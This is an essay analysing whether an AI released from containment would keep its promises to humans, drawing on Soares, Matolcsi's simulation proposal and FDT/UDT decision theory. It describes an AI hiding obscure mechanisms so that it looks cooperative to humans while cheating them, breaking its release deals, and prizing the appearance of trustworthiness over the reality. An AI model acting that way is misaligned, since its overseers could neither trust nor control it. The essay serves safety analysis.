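An AI could keep its deals with partners who can tell promise-keepers from promise-breakers and break its deals with everyone else. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises* compares such an AI to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. Suppose he asks $8,000 for a car that is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A mechanic will walk away from a broken car, so the salesman offers mechanics working cars and sells broken ones to buyers who can't tell the difference. A mechanic may know that the salesman cheats other buyers and still buy from him, because the mechanic can tell whether the car works.

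*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* suggests that AIs might check directly whether another AI plans to steal from them, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. If AIs can inspect one another's minds in these ways, they would learn little about an AI from its treatment of humans that they couldn't learn more reliably by inspecting it.

Soares gives an example of how an AI might deliberately make itself trustworthy to more capable observers but not to humans. It could add a few parts to its mind that are too obscure for humans to follow. Humans would see that most of the mind looked cooperative and hope for the best. A much more capable observer would see that the AI cooperates only with those who understand it well enough to find a password hidden inside it ("potato" in the example). If the observer said the password, the AI would deal honestly with it while still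 cheating the humans.

The trick could backfire, because the extra parts might keep some observers from understanding the AI and lead them to refuse to deal with it. Soares says he doesn't know whether this risk outweighs the benefit. But if many species release AIs they don't understand, an AI gains a great deal by being able to exploit its makers, and Soares would be surprised if the added complexity deterred other superintelligences.

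An AI could be selectively honest, keeping its promises only to partners who can check on it. This is probably the most serious objection to the idea that reputation would protect humans. But selective honesty is dangerous for an AI that expects to be surpassed. An AI that can check on its equals today may be unable to check on its successors in a few generations. If they followed the same rule, they could cheat it as freely as it cheated humans. It would do better if the strong kept their promises even to partners who couldn't check on them.

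An AI might instead protect itself by inspecting its successors while they are being built, when it can still understand them. Two AIs might also jointly design a third to enforce their agreements. Assadi warns that one party could hide a back door in the enforcer and that a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly. Neural networks are opaque, so an AI may not fully understand even its own network. If inspection works well across generations, AIs have little use for a general rule that protects the weak. If it works badly, they have to judge one another by past behaviour, and breaking a promise to humans could count against them.

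### Alien civilisations

An AI that spreads through space may meet other civilisations, and some might dislike dealing with an AI that betrayed its makers. They would have to learn about the betrayal first, perhaps by reading the AI's mind, since it might be the only surviving witness.

If humans release an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its promise, they are cooperating blindly, and Soares doubts that many alien minds would punish the AI for taking advantage of that. Any that did could influence the AI only by as much as their trade was worth to it. The AI gains half of everything it can reach from Earth by breaking its promise, and Soares thinks all its alien trading partners together probably couldn't offer as much. This argument depends on the promise being very large, so a threat to withhold a little trade might well protect a promise of one planet.

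Soares finds it more plausible that aliens would buy some humans. An AI might keep scans of human brains in case it met someone willing to pay for them, and kind aliens might then give those people somewhere to live. This outcome would depend on the aliens' compassion and wouldn't involve the AI keeping a promise.

### Simulators as observers

An AI may also wonder whether it is in a simulation run by a more advanced civilisation, which could see everything it does to humans. David Matolcsi (2024) builds a detailed proposal on this possibility in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Matolcsi traces the basic idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson.

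The plan is for humans who succeed in building an aligned superintelligence to use part of their wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. Some of these societies will lose control of their AIs, and the humans watch what each of those AIs does next. If it stops anyone from building another dangerous AI, leaves people free on Earth, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harms people, or tries to find out whether it is in a simulation before binding itself, it gets at most a computer to run on.

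Now consider an AI that has really taken over. It can't tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. Let r be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability r and gives up one planet, Earth, with probability 1 − r. Sparing them is worthwhile if

10r ≥ 1 − r

or if r is at least 1/11, about 9 percent. A CDT agent could follow this reasoning, because if it is in a simulation, sparing humans causes it to receive the planets. Matolcsi's plan pays AIs for leaving humans alone, but the simulators could pay them for keeping promises in the same way.

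The AI must commit to being kind before it learns whether it is in a simulation. As it grows and learns more about the universe, it may become confident that no one is simulating it, and it would then have no reason to be kind. An AI that waited to find out whether its world was real before committing would lose the reward if it was in a simulation.

### Soares's objection and the size of the request

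Soares had already argued against a version of this idea. Suppose humans promise to use their half of the universe to run many copies of the AI, and to give the copies 1 percent of the universe if they behave well. If the AI takes everything reachable from Earth, it ends up with 100 percent, and humans never get to run the copies. If it hands over half and collects the reward, it ends up with 51 percent. The AI therefore takes everything, because the reward is only a small part of the half it would have to give up.

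Matolcsi agrees. The new proposal avoids the problem because the resources come from worlds where humans succeeded by ordinary means, and because humans ask for only one planet and offer ten in return.

How far this can go depends on how likely humans were to succeed. Let q be that probability, and suppose the AI values resources in proportion to their amount. In the worlds where humans fail, which have probability 1 − q, it gives up a share s. In the worlds where they succeed, it receives a total payment P, spread over all the simulations. It accepts if

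q × P ≥ (1 − q) × s

| Chance that humans succeed (q) | Payment needed to save one planet | Payment needed to save half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 planet | half the universe |
| 1/3 | 2 planets | the whole universe |
| 1% | 99 planets | more than exists |
| one in a million | about a million planets | more than exists |

If the chance of success is below one in three, humans can't trade for half the universe even by offering everything they own. They can still trade for a single planet even if the chance is tiny, because the reachable universe contains so many planets.

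In comments that Matolcsi quotes, Soares replies to a similar proposal that the outcome may already be nearly fixed, so that if humans fail, they fail in almost every history that branches off from the present. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, its probability is about one in 4 × 10²², and the survivors could hardly get a single star in exchange for all the matter they had. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are nearly that bad, and adds that the AI should also consider civilisations that resemble ours more loosely, including those that diverged from ours 200 years ago, some of which may have been far more competent.

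Soares also asks why simulators would reward kindness to humans in particular, when they might just as well reward an AI for pursuing its own goals effectively or for filling space with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that an AI wondering who would simulate Earth at this moment will think first of Earth's own descendants, and that the successful humans among them have at least as much reason to run such a simulation as unaligned AIs do. That seems a reasonable guess, but the AI has to make it without direct evidence about the simulators.

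Soares and Matolcsi also disagree about whether a simulation could fool the AI. Soares expects the AI to recognise reality by the amount of computing power available there, which no human simulation could match. Matolcsi accepts this for simulations run by present-day humans, but argues that a civilisation that had spread across the universe could do much better. That civilisation would only have to fool a young AI, just capable enough to take over one planet, and could even interfere with the AI's thinking.

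Sparing Earth may also mean giving up more than one planet's resources, because if the AI has to build its first factories elsewhere to keep Earth habitable, it will start spreading through space later. Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of all reachable resources and thinks enough people would be willing to compensate the AI for it. The AI might still dismiss the argument as fanciful, or want things that no decent civilisation could give it. And if killing many people would help it take over before a rival did, the promise of a few planets wouldn't stop it, because holding back would risk losing the rest of the universe.

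Matolcsi thinks humans could ask for much more from an AI with limited wants, such as one that cares only about its own survival. The simulators could guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human goals, offer a 50 percent chance if it merely left people alone on Earth, and allow at most 25 percent if it harmed them without need. The AI might then give up almost the whole universe, since it has little use for it. It might instead keep the universe and run simulations in which its copies always survive, and Matolcsi doesn't know which it would prefer.

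An AI that always wants more might still spare Earth on a small chance that somebody is watching, because Earth is such a small part of what it could have. To give up half the universe for its reputation, it would need to believe that observers could offer or take away about as much, and it might never have reason to believe that.

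## Keeping a promise under functional and updateless decision theory

An AI that needs nobody, and that nobody can observe, might still keep its promise if it followed functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory (UDT) instead of CDT or EDT. Under FDT and UDT, an agent can have reason to give something in return for a benefit it already has, because it might never have received the benefit if it were the kind of agent that doesn't reciprocate.

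### Parfit's hitchhiker

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him into town if he agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The traveller cares only about himself and will never meet the driver again. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) treats dying in the desert as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

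The hitchhiker is in much the same position as the boxed AI, which gets its freedom first and owes the humans afterwards. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) includes the hitchhiker among its arguments for benevolence, which Turchin hopes future AIs will read.

Once in town, a CDT traveller and an EDT traveller both keep the money, for the same reasons they would defect in the boxed AI's place. Paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, and it adds no evidence of a rescue the traveller already knows about. If an EDT traveller had to decide without knowing whether the driver had picked him up, he would pay, because paying would then be evidence that she had.

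Both travellers can work this out while still in the desert. Neither can honestly say he will pay, so the driver almost always detects the lie and leaves him there.

FDT and UDT compare the two ways of behaving from the start. If the traveller is someone who pays, the driver believes him 99 percent of the time and he loses $1,000. The other 1 percent of the time she misreads him and he dies. His expected result is

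0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

If the hitchhiker is someone who would refuse to pay, the driver leaves him to die 99 percent of the time and gives him a free ride the other 1 percent, for an expected result of −$990,000. So under both theories he should pay, even when he is already safe in town.

| Theory | Value of paying, as judged in town | Value of refusing, as judged in town | Choice | Expected result from the start |
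|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse | −$990,000 |
| EDT | −$1,000 | $0 | Refuse | −$990,000 |
| FDT | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | Pay | −$10,990 |
| UDT | −$10,990 | −$990,000 | Pay | −$10,990 |

This result holds even if the driver is right much less than 99 percent of the time. Because the traveller's life is worth a thousand times the fare, paying is the better policy if she is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time.

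### FDT's rule

FDT treats an agent's way of making decisions as a mathematical function, which takes in beliefs and observations and gives out an action. The agent asks which output of this function would lead to the best result. Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories in a common form, in which the agent works out one of these expressions for every available action a and takes the action that scores highest:

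EDT: E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

V is how good the outcome is for the agent, and E is the expected value according to the agent's beliefs, P. The vertical bar means "given". Obs is what the agent observes, in this case x, and Act is what it physically does. G is a graph with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second depends on the first. CDT's graph contains only causal arrows, while FDT's also shows which variables depend on the result of the same calculation.

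The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets one variable to a chosen value and updates only the variables that its arrows lead to, directly or through other variables.

The quotation marks in the last line show that "FDT(P, G, x)" is the name of a variable in the agent's model of the world. The variable stands for the output of the agent's own decision procedure given the inputs P, G and x. Intervening on that output means supposing that the procedure gives a certain answer and then working out what else would be different.

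Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both give 7336 as the answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines that the sum has a different answer should imagine both displays changing. A good predictor's model of an agent is like the second calculator. Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence as a special case, but it doesn't include coincidences. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green doesn't change the other's color.

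At the cash machine, an FDT traveller first supposes that his procedure outputs "refuse" when he is in town. In that case, he would have foreseen his refusal in the desert, the driver would have seen through his promise, and she would probably have left him to die. He then supposes that the output is "pay", in which case she has probably rescued him and he is $1,000 poorer. He prefers the second outcome, so he pays. A CDT traveller intervenes only on the physical act of paying, which has no causal effect on the driver's earlier decision.

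The theories also treat observations differently. Once a CDT traveller sees that he is in town, he ignores every possibility in which he isn't. An FDT traveller uses the same observation only to identify what he is choosing, which is his procedure's output for someone in town. He still counts the possibility that the driver would have left him behind, although he knows she didn't. He doesn't believe his choice sends a signal into the past.

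People often summarise FDT as acting as one would have committed to act, which Soares sometimes hears as a misunderstanding. He says he would pay the driver because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He doesn't need to have committed earlier or thought about the problem beforehand.

### UDT's rule

UDT came first. According to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai posted the idea on the online forum LessWrong on 13 August 2009, before it had a name. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm receives an input X, containing all the AI's memories and sensory data, and has to choose an output Y. The world is like a computer program that runs this algorithm in one or more places. For each possible Y, the algorithm estimates how the world would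 unfold if it answered X with Y, and it chooses the Y with the highest expected utility:

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of everything the AI cares about, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if the output is Y, and U(E) is its utility. The algorithm never discards the histories that its observations seem to rule out.

Wei Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. An AI has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the AI for the $100. If it lands tails, she gives the AI $10,000, but only if she predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying can't win the AI anything, so under CDT and EDT it refuses. Under UDT it pays, because if the predictor is always right, an AI that pays on heads ends up with $5,050 on average, while one that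 refuses ends up with $100.

This goes further than the hitchhiker case, because the hitchhiker got his ride, while the AI gives something up for a benefit it knows it didn't get and never will.

In February 2010 Wei Dai revised the rule to choose a whole policy at once. The reason was a game in which two identical agents receive different inputs and win only if they give different outputs. Neither can solve this by considering its own input alone, but a policy such as "A if my number is 1, B if it is 2" solves it for both. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

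EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is a policy that assigns an output to every possible input, and M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest EU before looking at its input, and then does whatever f* prescribes for the input it gets. The hitchhiker has two policies to choose between, paying in town and refusing in town, and their values are the −$10,990 and −$990,000 worked out above. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, although their formula chooses single actions. They say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents.

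UDT agents can still learn from experience. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, should order hummus, even though avocado looked better under the prior. A defender replies in the comments that the best policy under the prior was always to order whichever sandwich one turned out to like. UDT departs from ordinary learning only when a policy's benefits depend on what the agent would do in situations other than its current one.

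### Binding oneself in advance

A CDT traveller still in the desert would make himself into someone who keeps promises if he could, as would a CDT agent still in its box.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent that can modify itself has reason to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind, but not in any that have already begun. Suppose humans copy an AI that uses CDT on Monday and study the copy to decide whether to release the original. On Tuesday the original gains the ability to rewrite itself. It now has reason to become an AI that keeps promises to anyone who studies it from Tuesday onwards, because the rewrite will affect what they find. But it has no reason to keep a promise that humans accepted because of Monday's copy, since it can no longer change that copy. An FDT agent would keep both kinds of promise, provided the copy was a good guide to what it would do.

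Some causal decision theorists accept this difference in treatment as rational. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory shouldn't advise its followers to abandon it as soon as they can. They add that binding oneself takes foresight and sometimes money, while an FDT agent needs neither. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* applies the point to AI, warning that agents with inconsistent plans have an incentive to modify themselves and that self-modification is inherently risky.

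MacAskill thinks CDT can explain what is attractive about FDT if one applies it to people's characters as well as their acts. On this view, the traveller does best to be someone who pays, even though the act of paying is irrational. Parfit similarly held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests changing what the agent wants. A CDT traveller who cares enough about the driver, or about keeping his word, will pay without any new theory. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. Developers who could reliably build such agents would have little need for deals with misaligned AIs, but an AI that couldn't otherwise win anyone's trust might give itself a desire to keep promises.

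### Constrained maximization and resolute choice

Philosophers defended this kind of promise-keeping well before FDT. Schwarz points out that FDT closely resembles a proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier compares a straightforward maximizer, which always does what will benefit it most, with a constrained maximizer, which cooperates with those it expects to cooperate in return, as long as it does better this way than if nobody cooperated. He argues that a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximizer, and that it is therefore rational to act as one. In cases like the hitchhiker, Parfit would accept that a rational agent would make this choice but deny that acting on it is therefore rational.

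Gauthier doesn't assume that people can read each other perfectly. Take the earlier game in which each side gets 3,000 from mutual peace and 1,000 from mutual attack, while a successful attacker gets 5,000 and its victim nothing. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them. Being constrained pays if

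2,000 × r × p > 4,000 × r × q + 1,000 × (1 − r) × q

The left side is what constrained maximizers gain from each other. The right side is the gains they give up by not cheating and the losses they suffer when others cheat them. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than 2.5 times q, rising to more than 6.5 times q if only a tenth is. A constrained maximizer therefore has to be much better at recognising others like it where cheats are common.

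Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), is about how a person carries out a plan over time. A sophisticated chooser foresees that he will refuse to pay in town, so he rules out any plan that includes paying. A resolute chooser adopts the best overall plan and carries it through because he adopted it, even if he would choose differently when considering the last step alone. McClennen defends resolute choice on the practical grounds that resolute choosers do better by their own standards and don't have to spend resources on binding themselves in advance.

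Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, tests all these views. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make the drinker painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine reads the person's intention at midnight, and the money arrives the next morning. The winner is then free not to drink. Kavka concluded that the money is harder to win than it looks, because anyone can foresee at midnight that they will have no reason to drink by the afternoon, and people can't intend to do what they know they will have no reason to do.

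A resolute chooser can win the million, because he plans to drink and then does. Gauthier later defended drinking too, proposing in a 1994 paper that people should keep an assurance if giving and keeping it leaves them better off than never giving it. Drinking passes this test, since a day's illness and a million dollars is better than neither. The boxed AI's promise also passes, since half the universe is better than staying in the box. Michael Bratman objects that by the afternoon the drinker already has the money and no longer controls whether he gets it, so a sensible planner would reconsider.

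In Kavka's toxin puzzle, what FDT recommends depends on how the machine reads the person's intention. If the reading depends on what the person's decision procedure will output in the afternoon, FDT recommends drinking the toxin. But if the machine detects only a state of mind at midnight, which a person could sincerely have and then abandon the next morning, the million doesn't depend on drinking, and FDT recommends not drinking. Similarly, an AI could make a sincere promise when humans release it and later find that FDT gives it no reason to keep that promise.

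### Paying when the loss is certain

MacAskill's main objection is that FDT sometimes recommends an option the agent knows is worse. In his example, the last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion, simulated the chooser and put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right. The predictor left a note saying that it was. FDT still recommends Left, because an agent who takes Left will almost never find a bomb there, so the policy saves $100 nearly every time. It would be worse than paying only if burning to death were worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

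MacAskill thinks any theory of rational choice should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if people know exactly what each option will bring them, they should take the best one. FDT and UDT both violate this principle.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a case even closer to an AI's deal in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Everyone on Earth falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9 percent of the time wakes only those she thinks will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. If being awake is worth more than a leg, then under FDT the people she has woken should go through with it. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because they are already awake. The released AI is likewise already free, and keeping its promise would mean giving up half the universe, a much larger sacrifice than a leg.

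People seem readier to accept this reasoning when someone else benefits. Many think that the hitchhiker should pay but would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent and they can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure, so these intuitions are unreliable. They suggest that the hitchhiker's case seems different partly because refusing to pay means betraying their rescuer. An AI without scruples wouldn't have that reason to treat the two problems differently.

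The most developed reply in the comments on MacAskill's essay, apparently by the researcher Abram Demski, is that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to face it. The bomb story implies that things could have gone differently, and UDT's choice has the best average outcome across all the ways they could have gone. Another commenter asks what the simulated chooser saw. If she saw no bomb, she would naturally have taken Left. Someone who does see a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake, and UDT also recommends that she take Right. This second reply works only for the version of the story in which the simulated chooser saw no bomb. The first defends UDT's choice despite the loss, which won't persuade anyone who thinks that only the actual situation matters.

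Schwarz makes a similar objection with blackmail. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and is certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing would be useless as a signal to future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless she is paid $1,000, but who blackmails only people she predicts will pay. If she mistakenly targets 0.09 percent of the people who would refuse, refusing costs an average of $900, less than paying, so under FDT the victim should refuse even after her letter has arrived. If her error rate is above 0.1 percent, the victim should pay under FDT. An AI that kept its promises for FDT's reasons would therefore also be hard to threaten.

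Defenders of FDT and CDT each measure success in a way that favours their own theory. FDT's defenders often say that its followers get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares claim this for "fair" problems, where outcomes depend only on what agents do, or would do, in the problem at hand, and not on which theory they follow. They admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents might do better over a lifetime than selfish CDT agents. But among travellers who have reached town, or people whom a blackmailer has targeted, CDT agents do better.

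Schwarz also doubts that FDT counts only the effects of an agent's own character. He imagines a man who is deciding whether to have children and knows they would make him miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man might not exist, so under FDT he should have them and be miserable. One reader replies that if every generation reasoned this way, the first father would have had no such motive, so the case can't arise. Schwarz meant the fathers' choices to be likely, but not certain, to match, and he sees no sense in which the FDT followers in his example do better.

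### Supposing something impossible

FDT also requires an agent to reason as if a mathematical truth were false. If its decision procedure outputs "pay", it is mathematically impossible for that procedure to output "refuse" on the same input, but to compare the two options the agent has to work out what the world would be like if it did. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for this. Their formula takes the graph of dependencies as given, and they describe working out that graph from evidence as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

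Schwarz explains why it is hard to say what would happen if FDT recommended refusing to pay. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended refusing, the driver would both leave the traveller behind and rescue him. There are weaker ways of supposing something false, but Schwarz knows of no good model of them for mathematical falsehoods.

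MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator whose answers have a minus sign exactly when ours don't. It may be doing different sums, or its makers may use the minus sign to mark positive numbers instead of negative ones. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay replies that this doesn't matter as long as knowing one calculator's output helps you work out the other's. The commenter imagines twins whose minds run in two programming languages that are identical except that capital and lowercase letters are swapped. Each twin can prove that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does, so each can conclude that they will act alike.

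A harder problem is that many predictors don't model anyone's reasoning. MacAskill gives the example of a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Her prediction doesn't seem to depend on the chooser's decision procedure, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill also thinks there is no sharp line between such a predictor and one who simulates the chooser, yet FDT's recommendation must change somewhere between them.

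The hitchhiker's driver is an intermediate case. She may know nothing about how he reasons, but if he knows what he will do in town and his face shows it, her prediction depends on his decision procedure through his own forecast. If she rescued him because people with his accent usually pay, her prediction wouldn't depend on his decision procedure, and under FDT he should keep the money.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that these difficulties are technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow from unproved statements, some of which must be false, and people are fairly good at noticing when others are predicting them. According to the comment that appears to be Demski's, FDT's vagueness was also partly deliberate, since the name was meant to cover a family of theories. UDT is clearer in problems with a single decision-maker. Given the probability that the driver will stop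 for a traveller with each policy, UDT can compare the policies without supposing anything impossible. This is enough to solve the hitchhiker problem, but somebody still has to supply the probabilities.

### Unsolved problems in UDT

Wei Dai later came to think that UDT had made decision theory more puzzling than ever. UDT assumes that an agent has its own source code, and can therefore treat the connection between its choices and another agent's as a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans can't do this, and Wei Dai didn't know how they should reason about such connections instead. It was also unclear how to define suppositions about logical facts, or whether the resulting theory would lead to reasonable decisions. When listing these problems, Wei Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of them and had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

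One difficulty came up in the discussion under the original post. Suppose two people each design an AI, and the AIs will play one prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. If it is rational for the designers to defect in such a game, they should apparently build AIs that defect too, even if this means adding an exception to UDT.

UDT also needs a point of view from which to choose the best policy. With a coin toss, this can be the moment before the coin lands. But an AI also learns by thinking. If the predictor in the counterfactual mugging uses the twentieth digit of pi instead of a coin, the AI can calculate the digit, and it isn't clear whether it should still follow the policy that looked best before the calculation. Soares accepts that there is no good general account of this yet. An AI deciding whether to keep a promise would face the same question if, after making the promise,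 it had worked out that humans were always going to release it.

Selfishness also causes trouble, because copying a selfish AI can change what it wants. Suppose that an AI makes a copy of itself, and one of the two must choose between one scoop of ice cream for itself and two for the other. Before the copying, a selfish AI would want the chooser to pick the two scoops, since it might end up as either copy. Afterwards, a chooser that cares only about itself would take the one scoop. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them, avoids this particular problem.

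Academic philosophers have largely rejected these theories. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but according to Bentham's Bulldog, neither Levinstein nor any other academic decision theorist accepts it. A commenter replies that many accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment theory* (2026) describes the debate as an impasse. To resolve it, the paper proposes treating the theories' recommendations as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from rational choice in the usual sense. This might make the recommendations easier to accept, but it doesn't change them.

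### If the humans predict well

Suppose the humans guarding the boxed AI can predict perfectly whether it will keep its promise, and release it only if it will. The AI then gets half of all future resources if its policy is to keep the promise, and nothing if its policy is to defect. Under UDT, it should keep the promise even when the humans are helpless and it could take everything. The same is true under FDT, as long as the prediction depends on the AI's own decision procedure. A CDT or EDT agent will defect unless it bound itself before the humans assessed it, so without such a commitment they will leave it in the box.

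In this case, the AI keeps its promise only because the humans would otherwise have left it in the box. Neither theory recommends gratitude, or giving the humans more than the AI had to promise. If they would have let it out regardless of what it did afterward, both theories recommend keeping everything, as CDT does. Most of the hope this reasoning offers therefore depends on how well humans can predict an AI more capable than they are.

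## When a promise pays: the human decision must depend on the AI's future conduct

To give an AI a reason to keep its promise, humans have to be more likely to release it if it will keep its word than if it won't. They don't have to predict this perfectly, but how much more likely they have to be depends on how much the AI has promised to pay.

### The detection condition

Let k be the probability that humans release the AI if it is going to keep its promise, and b the probability that they release it if it is going to break it. Release is worth B to the AI, keeping the promise costs it C, and staying in the box is worth nothing. A promise-keeper gets B − C if the humans let it out, and a promise-breaker gets the whole of B. Keeping the promise is therefore the better policy if

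k × (B − C) > b × B

or, rearranged,

C/B < 1 − b/k

This is the detection condition. The left side is the share of its gains that the AI has promised away. The right side measures how strongly the humans' decision depends on what the AI will do. It equals 1 if they never release a promise-breaker, in which case even a promise of nearly all the gains is worth keeping, and 0 if they are just as likely to release a promise-breaker as a promise-keeper.

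| Share promised (C/B) | k | b | Value of keeping | Value of breaking | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Break |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | Keep |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Break |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.60 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.30 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Break |

The values are fractions of B. The humans in the first row have some skill, since they are one and a half times as likely to release a promise-keeper as a promise-breaker. That gives the AI enough reason to keep a promise to give up as much as a third of what it gains, but not half. When b equals k, making the promise smaller doesn't help, because the AI gains nothing by keeping even a small one.

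Only the ratio of b to k matters, so caution alone doesn't give the AI more reason to keep its promise. If nervous humans halve their chance of releasing any AI at all, b and k both fall by half and the ratio stays the same. If humans release 2 percent of promise-keepers and 0.1 percent of promise-breakers, they will release few AIs, but any AI they do release has reason to keep a promise of up to 95 percent. If they release 99 percent and 90 percent, that limit falls to about 9 percent.

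B and C measure what the AI cares about, which may not be proportional to its resources. If an AI's satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, giving up half of them reduces its satisfaction by only 29 percent. For the promise to be worth keeping, humans would then need to be 1.4 times as likely to release a promise-keeper as a promise-breaker, instead of twice as likely.

The formula also shows why an AI might put more effort into seeming trustworthy than into being trustworthy. One more percentage point of trust is worth B/100 to an AI that will break its promise but only (B − C)/100 to one that will keep it. If the AI promises half of B, so that C = B/2, the extra point is worth twice as much to the promise-breaker.

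All of this applies to an AI that follows functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT). An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and hasn't bound itself in advance breaks its promise in every row of the table.

### How accurate the prediction must be

Newcomb's problem has much the same structure. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better if a is above 0.5005. The predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip, because someone who takes one box gives up just $1,000, a thousandth of the prize.

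An AI that promises half of everything gives up much more than one that promises a tenth, so the humans have to be more accurate. If they are equally good at recognising promise-keepers and promise-breakers, they must be right more than two thirds of the time for a promise of half, while 52.7 percent is enough for a promise of a tenth.

The version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes is closer to the AI's situation than the usual version. In the usual version, someone who takes one box gives up the thousand dollars even if that box is empty, whereas the AI has to keep its promise only if the humans release it. If seeing the million counts as being released, the policy of leaving the thousand behind satisfies the detection condition whenever b/k is less than 0.999. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that most people who take both boxes leave with only $1,000, but still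 thinks taking both is the rational choice. The detection condition won't change his mind, because it only identifies the cases in which FDT and UDT recommend keeping the promise.

### Humans who would have released it anyway

Soares's 2022 essay opens with a variation on Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts a million dollars in one box and a thousand in another, then invites an FDT agent to take either or both. The agent takes both, because Omicron put the million in without considering what the agent would do, so leaving the thousand behind wouldn't have made the million any more likely. This surprises an onlooker who has heard that FDT agents take one box. In the terms of the detection condition, k and b are both 1.

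For the same reason, an FDT agent defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock will cooperate whatever the agent does. Soares argues that these agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, and have no general fondness for others who cooperate.

Soares allows one exception. Suppose a tenth of the agent's opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs from the earlier game of attacking and ignoring, an agent that cooperates with everyone gets 3,000 each time. One that exploits rocks gets 5,000 from them but only 1,000 from everyone else, an average of 1,400. Cooperating with rocks is the better strategy as long as they make up less than half of the agent's opponents. Soares doubts that this would help humans, because half the universe is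 too much for the other opponents to outweigh. He doubts that alien trading partners would help for the same reason.

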